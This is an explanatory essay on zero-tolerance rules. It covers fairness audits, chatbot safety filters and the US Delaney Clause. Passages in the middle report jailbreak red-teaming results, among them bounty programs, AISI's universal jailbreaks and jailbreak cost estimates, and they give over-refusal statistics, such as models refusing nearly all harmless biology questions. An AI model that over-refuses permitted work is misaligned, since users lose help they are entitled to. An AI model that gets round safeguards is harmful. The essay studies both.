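| True gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 33,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.3 million |

Detecting a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people, and no sample is large enough to show that the gap is zero. ProPublica had data on 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, the only people who count toward the false positive rate. That was enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4.5 points. The gap it found was 21 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap in PPV was only four points. If the true values were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, so even data on more than 6,000 people can't quite settle whether COMPAS had equal predictive values.

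Bias against smaller groups is even harder to detect. A tool might treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, but treat older Black women badly. To find out, an auditor has to split the data by sex, race and age together, which may leave only 100 people in a group. By comparing two groups of 100, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. Even if the comparison group is very large, the smallest gap they can reliably detect is still about 13 points.

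Splitting the data also produces more false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, or 780 possible pairs. Even if the tool treats all of them identically, an auditor who tests every pair at the usual 5% level should still expect about 39 apparent cases of bias. The auditor can demand stronger evidence for each pair, but then needs data on even more people. Bell and colleagues also point out that base rates usually differ more among these smaller groups than among the larger ones, which makes it harder to keep all the measures close together.

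### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has long had a more practical approach. In 1978, federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who are selected) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, or disproportionate harm to the group, if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants, for example, can hire as few as 40% of female applicants and stay within the limit.

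This is a stated tolerance that an employer can check with simple arithmetic, but it is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers. An employer could also defend a test that failed the rule by showing that the test was related to the job.

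The caution about small numbers is necessary. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a 50% chance of being hired, and 20 men and 20 women apply. One group's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time, by luck. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this would almost never happen.

The four-fifths rule can also conflict with accurate prediction. If 50% of applicants in one group and 20% in another would do a job well, a perfect hiring test would select exactly those people, and the ratio of the selection rates would be 0.4, half of the 0.8 the rule requires. To comply, the employer could raise the second group's rate to 40%, but at least half of those hires would do badly. Or it could turn away half of the good applicants in the first group. Whether either is worthwhile depends partly on why the groups differ, which can't be determined from the ratio. New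 York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish ratios of this kind but sets no minimum.

A numerical tolerance doesn't remove the need for data either. If the law allows a five-point gap and a tool's true gap is 4.9 points, an auditor would need data on millions of people to show that the tool complies. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) proves a related result, that choosing the best policy within a fairness tolerance takes a great deal of data when the tolerance is close to one at which the best policy changes. Whoever is choosing then has to collect more data or pick a more conservative tolerance. A firm can similarly aim for a gap well below the legal limit, but an absolute rule leaves it no smaller gap to aim for.

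### Language models

All of this applies directly when an employer uses a language model to sort applicants into "interview" and "reject". The model makes a yes-or-no prediction, and an auditor can count its errors, at least for the applicants whose later performance the employer sees. Most uses of a chatbot are harder to audit this way. For example, a request to improve an email has no correct answer, so it has no false positive rate.

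*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the usual definitions of fairness can work for large language models (LLMs). One old idea is to hide sensitive information from the system, as when a lender removes gender from its loan data. This fails for text because clues to gender, nationality and class are everywhere in it. In the paper's example, Alice found a trip to South America easy because of a childhood in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" removes both the reason the trip was easy and the hint that Alice went to Brazil.

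Sensitive information is also sometimes useful. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every sensitive attribute from a general-purpose model would leave it with too little information to be useful. Current methods aren't precise enough to keep the information and suppress it only in tasks where it shouldn't be used.

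It is also unclear which people the developer should compare. A court can check a risk tool on the defendants in its county, but a chatbot serves many populations, and a model that is fair in one may be unfair in another.

Combining systems can also introduce bias, even when each system is fair on its own. Suppose a résumé filter and an interview scorer each pass 50% of applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, both tools pass the same people, so 50% of the group passes both. In the second group, the two results are unrelated, so only 25% passes both. The second group's overall selection rate is half the first group's, well below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

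Anthis and colleagues also warn against reading too much into bias benchmarks, which typically check whether a model's answers change when a prompt mentions a different race or gender. A model can do well on such a test and still be unfair in actual use. A score of zero bias shows only how the model behaved on the benchmark's prompts, and a clean safety test has much the same limit.

The word "impossibility" in their title is stronger than their argument supports. They did not develop their claims mathematically, and they acknowledge that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. They also write that several fairness measures can't all be satisfied at once in the real world "even to an approximation", which is hard to reconcile with what Bell and colleagues found. Their case against a general guarantee of fairness is stronger, since nobody can list all the people, tasks and sensitive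 attributes that a chatbot will encounter. They recommend testing models in specific uses, with data on what real users ask. A regulator could, for example, choose a measure, a tolerance and a sample size for a model that screens nurses' job applications in one country.

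## Can a chatbot be made never to give a harmful answer?

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is also useless, so nobody would want it. It is harder to determine how much usefulness a firm must give up as it brings the rate of harmful answers closer to zero, and whether it can reach zero with a product that people still use.

### The price of a stricter filter

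Many firms guard a chatbot with a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads a conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The firm picks a cutoff, and the system blocks every conversation that scores above it. Some harmless conversations score higher than some harmful ones, because a nurse who asks about lethal doses can sound like a poisoner. So a lower cutoff blocks more harmful conversations but also more harmless ones.

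The invented chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, each treated here as one request, and the model answers everything the filter lets through. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the filter receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and nearly 100 million harmless ones.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
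| Harmful requests missed per day | 500 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 100,000 | about 5 million |

The stricter filter prevents 490 more harmful answers a day but blocks 4.9 million more harmless requests, or 10,000 for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff is well worth making if the harmful answers would help somebody start an epidemic, but absurd if they are insulting jokes. An absolute rule gives no weight to the blocked requests, so it favors the stricter filter in both cases. Even with that filter, the firm still breaks the rule ten times a day.

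These numbers describe a choice between two particular filters. A better classifier can both miss less harm and block fewer harmless requests, and classifiers have been improving.

### Two meanings of "zero jailbreaks"

A promise of zero jailbreaks could mean that no jailbreak attempt succeeds, or that no successful input exists. A firm can estimate the share of attempts that succeed by collecting attempts and counting the successes. The second claim covers every possible prompt, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so no test could cover them all.

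A firm can cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed a hundredfold and still have a chatbot that can be made to give harmful answers. A low success rate can also be misleading, because people can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 of them has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that stops one version of a trick will often stop the next. But anyone who finds a jailbreak that works can reuse it and share it with others.

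Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behavior.

### Anthropic's tests of its own filters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence on filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. They used language models to turn the list into a large set of example conversations, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

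The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the team estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine contained answers to more than six.

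This is impressive, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. At that rate, the invented chatbot would refuse about 44 million requests a day.

The team then built an improved version to block information about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results don't show how well the improved version resists human attacks.

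In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several later designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
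| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal signals | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability, which is very little evidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference in computation is clearer, since the last system adds about 3.5% as much as the first, which makes it much easier for a firm to run on all its traffic.

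Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks models at the invitation of the firms that make them. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but that they had become much harder to find. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

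Most of that progress has been on the topics where firms have invested most. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful content. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so firms can't count on smarter models being harder to jailbreak.

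In 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies the model), as cited by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

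In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking chatbots. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300. A price is more useful here than a yes or no, because a regulator can use it to judge roughly who can afford the attack. For example, a government could spend $14,000, though a teenager probably wouldn't.

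The newest models do better again. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5%. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports no critical-severity jailbreaks and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filters still block some harmless uses.

### One jailbreak and a suspended model

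In June 2026 the US government came close to treating a single jailbreak as a violation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

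Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but it also names the models. Simon Willison, a programmer, quoted a news report from the time that said one way to resolve the dispute was to make sure Anthropic's models "can't be jailbroken". Willison added that this may be impossible, and Anthropic also calls full robustness "probably impossible".

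The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A small jailbreak may then only get an attacker answers to some of those harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For the invented chatbot, 5% would be 5 million conversations a day, the same as for the stricter filter.

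Some users met refusals far more often than the average. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and about 35% of another test made up of long professional tasks. This was less harmful to users than a flat refusal, because a weaker Claude model answered instead. Anthropic changed the biology filters in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

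A firm can also reduce the trade-off by finding out who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters, while approved cybersecurity and biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos. This helps a hospital laboratory more than a student, and it does not stop a malicious user who has been approved.

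Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score near the bottom, but a rule against all jailbreaks would treat it the same as a level 4.

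### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but aren't. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known collections: XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Leading models now do very well on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "close to saturated". That study gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from public collections.

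Over-refusal is still a problem. Fable 5 refused a third of the tasks on one test in the same year. The problem seems to have moved to specialized subjects and newer kinds of models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports over-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni, both of which process audio. Some audio models struggle both to answer harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety.

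*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more often when users said they worked in criminal law, even though lawyers have good reasons to ask about crimes. Safety training is a likely cause. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject harmless prompts that share words with them.

A low refusal rate is ambiguous too, because a model may rarely refuse out of good judgment or because its safeguards are weak. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore gave 19 models 141 prompts about biological research and, separately, 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse. Each model received each of the 15 prompts five times. The benchmark's standard for a well-aligned model is to refuse at least 95% of the time, which permits three failures in 75 tries even though every prompt in this set deserves refusal.

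### Limits on any filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a firm can't build a filter with no gaps, at least if the filter sits outside the model and can't see its inner workings. The paper relies on the standard assumption in cryptography that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If that is true, then in some cases no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a similar barrier applies to filters on replies.

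Intuitively, a powerful model can understand things that a cheaper filter can't. A firm could close the gap by making the filter as capable as the model, but then it would have to pay for a second model and make sure that it too has good judgment. The paper concludes that a firm can't build an intelligent model and rely on a filter for judgment.

This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't predict how often a filter will fail on real traffic or how much an attacker would have to spend, so it is compatible with the large improvements that AISI and Anthropic measured. Filters that use a model's internal signals, like the first stage of Anthropic's latest system, also have more information than the black-box setting allows. Still, the result gives regulators a good reason not to demand proof that a filter will stop every harmful prompt.

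### Why some answers will be false

Some absolute rules, such as China's 2023 draft, cover false statements as well as dangerous ones. Unlike dangerous statements, false ones don't require an attacker, because a model can give a false answer to an ordinary question, such as when someone was born.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a statistical reason in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Suppose a model learns from a large set of statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once in the set. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of items seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. So roughly 20% of such statements outside the set concern birthdays the model has never seen.

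A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, so about 20% of its statements about birthdays will concern birthdays missing from its training data. Nothing else in the data reveals the right date, and a random guess is correct about one time in 365. Nearly 20% of these statements will therefore be false, even if everything in the training data was true.

The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern. It doesn't predict mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears in thousands of documents, or about sums, which a model can work out. Its definition of truth is also odd. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that a "fact" in this framework is a statement that belongs to the source of the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct new discovery. This matters a lot for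 a model that proves new theorems, though little for questions about birthdays.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a broader argument. A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, because it would give the true ones a much higher probability. So on subjects where no model can reliably tell the two apart, a model trained in the usual way will write some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues say this also applies to models that reason at length or search for documents.

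Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know". A program with a fixed list of correct answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false statement. So the "must" in the 2023 title holds only for calibrated models that don't abstain. Firms also train models further after the first stage, which can teach them to abstain but may make them less calibrated.

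Models still guess partly because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence level t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess has an expected score of

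p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and at t = 0.99 it costs 99. A rule that allows no false statements sets t to 1, which makes the penalty infinite. A model trained that way should keep quiet whenever it has any doubt, even if it is 99% sure that a user's chest pain needs an ambulance.

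## What happened when US food law banned every cancer-causing additive?

The Delaney Clause has banned cancer-causing additives in US food since 1958. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the clause, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s looking for ways around it.

### Why Congress chose zero

In 1958 the government proposed a law requiring new food additives to be shown to be "safe" before anyone could sell them. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted an outright ban on additives that cause cancer. Merrill (1988) reports in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that the department overseeing FDA opposed Delaney's ban at first, but gave way once the text left FDA free to interpret animal test results. Merrill, a law professor, was FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977 and took part in some of the later decisions.

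Under the final wording, FDA could not treat an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical ban for colors in 1960. FDA could still judge the evidence, such as whether benign tumors counted or whether a result in one sex of one species was enough. But once FDA found that an additive caused cancer, it could no longer consider how small the risk was.

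Arthur Flemming, the secretary of the department, told Congress in 1960 that he saw no basis for letting FDA set a permitted level, because "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to find a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. He thought that people's exposure to some carcinogens they couldn't avoid made it more important not to add others on purpose. If scientists learned how to set a safe dose, he said, the department would ask Congress for the power to do so. Other witnesses said safe levels could already be set, but the House committee thought their proposals would weaken the clause.

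### More tests and better instruments

Supporters of the clause expected it to affect very few substances. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who favored a ban could name only four direct food additives, eight food colors and three classes of contaminants as likely targets.

Then scientists began to test chemicals systematically. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that four human carcinogens were known in 1958 and 37 by 1978, when more than 500 substances were also known to cause cancer in animals. The National Cancer Institute tested about 200 chemicals over eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic. The biochemist Bruce Ames, who reported that figure, noted that the institute may have picked suspicious chemicals first. But he thought that even if the true share was only 10%, a policy that assumed carcinogens were rare had a serious problem.

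The tests used very high doses because they involved so few animals. If none of 50 rats develops a tumor, the true risk could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, which would be a catastrophe in a food that millions of people eat. Laboratories therefore feed the animals far more of the chemical than any person would eat. This makes weak carcinogens easier to find, but scientists then have to guess what happens at ordinary doses.

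Chemists also got much better at finding traces. Between 1930 and 1979, the smallest amount of a chemical they could measure fell by a factor of up to ten million. In the mid-1950s, a chemist who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in food usually reported zero. When FDA researchers analyzed 120 foods in the early 1980s, they found residues of 60 chemicals, and Merrill estimates that the methods of 1955 would have missed 39 of them.

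This changed what the clause required, even though its wording stayed the same. For traces, it now required a perfectly clean product, because a manufacturer can't leave out a trace that nobody has detected yet.

Meanwhile, researchers were finding carcinogens in charred meat, moldy peanuts and many other ordinary foods. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet played a part in nearly a third of all cancers, but that chemical additives accounted for no more than 1%. FDA officials grew uncomfortable with a law that made them automatically ban traces of synthetic chemicals when the rest of people's diet probably posed a greater risk.

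### What counts as an additive

The clause applies only to "food additives", so the FDA could avoid it by deciding that a substance was not a food additive. Congress had already exempted pesticides on raw crops, substances approved before 1958 and ingredients that experts generally recognized as safe.

PCBs, industrial chemicals that cause cancer, posed a harder problem because they were getting into rivers and then into fish. The legal definition of an additive covers substances whose intended use can reasonably be expected to put them in food, directly or indirectly. Read literally, it could have made all contaminated fish illegal. In 1974 the FDA concluded that such contaminants weren't additives because they did nothing useful in the food, so it could set limits for them.

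The same reasoning worked less well for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold that probably causes liver cancer in people. Although a raw peanut is not an additive, a peanut used in peanut butter is an ingredient and may carry aflatoxin. Merrill reports that FDA never publicly explained why the clause did not apply to peanut butter.

FDA also decided that some carcinogens did not "induce cancer" in the law's sense. Selenium is a nutrient that farm animals need, but large doses had caused liver tumors in laboratory animals. In 1973 FDA proposed to allow it in animal feed, reasoning that the tumors appeared only after selenium had damaged the liver, and that smaller doses did not damage it. The approval drew little attention, though according to Merrill it was the first time FDA knowingly approved the deliberate addition of an animal carcinogen to food.

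FDA's reasoning about hair dye was weaker. Lead acetate causes cancer in rats and mice that eat it, and a tiny amount passes through the scalp of people who dye their hair with it. The clause for colors that people don't swallow requires "appropriate" tests, and in 1980 FDA decided that feeding studies were not appropriate for this dye. Merrill could find little analysis behind that decision. FDA seems to have concluded that the dye was safe and then looked for a justification.

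### Contaminants inside an additive

Some additives appeared harmless themselves but contained traces of a carcinogen. FDA's policy was to reject them until better instruments revealed a carcinogen in Green No. 6, a color already in use. Under a new policy adopted in 1982, FDA applied the clause only if the dye as a whole caused cancer in tests, and judged the contaminant under the ordinary safety standard. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at between one in 15 million and one in 150 million, and approved the dye.

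Glenn Scott, a persistent critic of FDA, sued over a related dye, Green No. 5, arguing that the clause barred any additive containing a carcinogen. A federal appeals court sided with FDA in 1984. FDA's policy of judging the dye as a whole was sensible, and drug regulators also set limits for impurities that manufacturers can't remove. But the policy depended on an animal test showing that the whole dye didn't cause cancer, and a test on a few hundred animals could easily miss the effect of a trace carcinogen.

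A similar question arose over a plastic soda bottle made by Monsanto. In 1977 FDA's commissioner ruled that the bottle was a food additive because some acrylonitrile, a carcinogen, would move from the plastic into the drink. The commissioner predicted this from tests of an older version of the bottle, though no test had detected it in the newest version. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1979 and told FDA that it could disregard amounts too small to matter. FDA eventually approved the bottle, reasoning that the acrylonitrile was only a contaminant of the plastic. FDA soon cited the court's opinion in a case about the Delaney Clause, although the opinion had not interpreted that clause.

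### The meaning of "no residue"

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. It was already known to cause cancer in animals when Congress passed the clause. FDA stopped approving new DES products, but companies with older approvals kept selling theirs, which gave them an advantage over new sellers. Congress removed this advantage in 1962 by adding an exception to the clause. Farmers could give animals a carcinogenic drug if "no residue" would be found in the meat, milk or eggs using an FDA-approved method.

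A cow might therefore pass or fail depending on the laboratory's equipment. Leonor Sullivan, a congresswoman from Missouri, reminded the House that the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after later tests found residues in their skin. She proposed deleting the exception, but the House rejected her proposal.

DES soon proved Sullivan right. Until 1971, tests found none of it in beef liver if farmers stopped using it 48 hours before slaughter. A new method then detected some, so FDA extended the waiting period to seven days. The following year, inspectors found more. Studies with radioactive DES eventually detected traces 120 days after a pellet was implanted in an animal. FDA withdrew its approvals of DES, lost in court, restored them, and withdrew them for good in 1979.

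FDA wanted a standard that wouldn't change with every new instrument, so in 1973 it proposed one based on risk. A drug's maker would use animal tests to estimate how much residue would give a person a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million, and supply a method that could detect that amount. FDA would ignore any residue the method missed. It later relaxed the risk figure to one in a million.

By 1995 its regulations went further, and treated even a detected residue as "no residue" if the amount was below the level of significant risk. FDA and EPA asked the Justice Department whether this was legal. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) gave three answers:

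- FDA may reject a method that is not sensitive enough.
- FDA does not have to adopt a more sensitive method whenever one becomes available.
- If an approved method does find a residue, FDA may not call it "no residue", however small the risk.

According to a footnote in the opinion, FDA could get much the same result by approving a method that detects residues only down to the level of significant risk. The same trace in a steak could therefore be legal or illegal depending on whether the test FDA chose detected it. This is an odd way to regulate cancer risk, but it gave drug makers a detection limit to aim for.

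### The saccharin ban

In April 1977 FDA proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener that many diabetics used. A Canadian government study had found malignant tumors in male rats that ate saccharin and whose parents had also eaten it. FDA could not avoid a ban in its usual ways, because saccharin was clearly an additive, people ate it directly, and the tumors seemed to come from the saccharin itself rather than a contaminant. FDA also estimated the cancer risk at about one in 10,000, which was too high to dismiss as trivial.

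Consumers, doctors and manufacturers protested, and Congress quickly barred FDA for two years from acting on the existing animal tests. By 1988 it had renewed this moratorium four times. In the meantime, Congress required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes tumors in rats in a way that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

Some critics suspected that FDA had invoked the clause to make it look ridiculous, since the ordinary safety standard would also have justified the saccharin ban. Merrill writes that the officials acted reluctantly, after running out of excuses not to. It's also unfair to blame the clause alone for FDA's failure to consider how useful saccharin was to diabetics, because FDA held that it couldn't weigh benefits under the ordinary standard either.

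Congress kept saccharin on the market but left the Delaney Clause in place for everything else. Merrill thinks some FDA officials concluded from this that Congress would exempt a popular product but never reform the clause, so the agency would have to reform it itself.

### Two dyes and a one-in-a-million line

FDA made its boldest attempt at an exception to the ban in 1986, with Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes used in cosmetics such as lipstick and face powder. FDA accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. But a panel of government scientists, using assumptions more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it, estimated that the lifetime risk to a user was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and approved both dyes.

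To do so, FDA claimed a de minimis exception, although the clause mentions none. It said additives with a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million would generally qualify. The agency had already used that threshold in 1985 for methylene chloride, a solvent that leaves traces in decaffeinated coffee.

The D.C. Circuit illustrated how small a one-in-a-million risk is by comparing it with eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin every 250 days, or with spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where there is more cosmic radiation, instead of Washington. The risk from the red dye was one in nine million, and the risk from the orange dye was about one in 19 billion.

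The next table shows how many people would get cancer if the entire US population of the time, about 240 million, faced each estimated risk for a lifetime. The true numbers would have been much lower, because most people didn't use these products that heavily and the estimates were cautious.

| Substance | Estimated lifetime risk | Cancers among 240 million people | Outcome by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
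| Saccharin | 1 in 10,000 | 24,000 | Congress blocked the ban |
| Methylene chloride in decaffeinated coffee | 1 in a million | 240 | FDA left it on the market |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | 27 | The court rejected FDA's approval |
| Contaminant in Green No. 6 | 1 in 15 million | 16 | FDA approved the dye |
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | 0.01 | The court rejected FDA's approval |

The safest substance in the table lost its approval, and the one with the highest estimated risk stayed in diet soda.

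The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the two dyes in court, disputing FDA's power to act on the risk estimates but not the estimates themselves. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges agreed that the risks were trivial, and said that courts normally presume an agency may ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". They concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been that rigid here. The law required FDA to weigh several factors for other hazards, but barred it from listing any dye it found to cause cancer. The House committee had also considered and rejected letting scientists approve minute amounts of a carcinogen.

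The government also argued that the dyes didn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even though they gave rats cancer, because the risk at ordinary doses was negligible. Merrill reports that FDA adopted this argument under pressure from the Justice Department. The judges saw it as the first argument "in a new guise" and rejected it too.

The judges also pointed out that the ban could make people less safe, because the clause is absolute only about cancer. If a company can't use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million, it can legally switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way and has a risk of one in 10 million, which doubles the danger. The court used these numbers as an illustration and didn't identify a company that had made such a switch. But the clause doesn't prevent it, and as far as the judges could tell, nobody had mentioned the problem to Congress.

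Still, the judges could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. Legislators were frightened of cancer, and they thought people would lose almost nothing by giving up a few dyes. Delaney had told a hearing that colors had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". If the rule turned out to be a mistake, Congress could change it. The court thought the time for this "may well have arrived", but that judges couldn't make the change themselves.

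### Pesticides leave the clause

EPA, which regulates pesticides, tried the same argument and also lost. Pesticide residues on raw crops were exempt from the clause, but some residues in processed food counted as additives. A residue could therefore be legal on a tomato but illegal once processing concentrated it in tomato paste. EPA refused to revoke its approval of several carcinogenic pesticides whose risks it considered trivial. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court held that Congress had meant to ban all carcinogenic additives "regardless of amount or significance of risk".

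This time the clause affected a large part of the food supply, and Congress did change the law. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the clause and held them to a single standard in raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The standard sets no numerical limit, so EPA has to decide how much risk it allows, but EPA may consider the size of the risk, which the clause had forbidden. Food additives and colors stayed under the old rule.

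### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye used in candy, cakes and frosting. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics such as lipstick because it had caused thyroid tumors in rats, but left a separate approval for food in place for more than 30 years.

In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned FDA to apply the clause to food as well. FDA agreed in January 2025, although it didn't think the dye was dangerous. In its order in the Federal Register (2025), FDA explained that the tumors appeared in male rats on diets with up to 4% dye, through a hormonal process to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Studies found no such cancers in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. The highest dose that didn't cause the relevant thyroid effects in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, more than 140 times FDA's highest estimate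 of what people consume.

FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm, the same phrase Congress had chosen for pesticides. It banned the dye anyway "as a matter of law". A public comment argued that FDA had to consider reasonable alternatives to a ban, but FDA replied that the clause gave it no discretion to do so.

The ban on Red No. 3 has not yet taken effect. Food makers may use the dye until January 15, 2027, and makers of swallowed drugs may use it until January 18, 2028. Products they color before those dates will stay legal.

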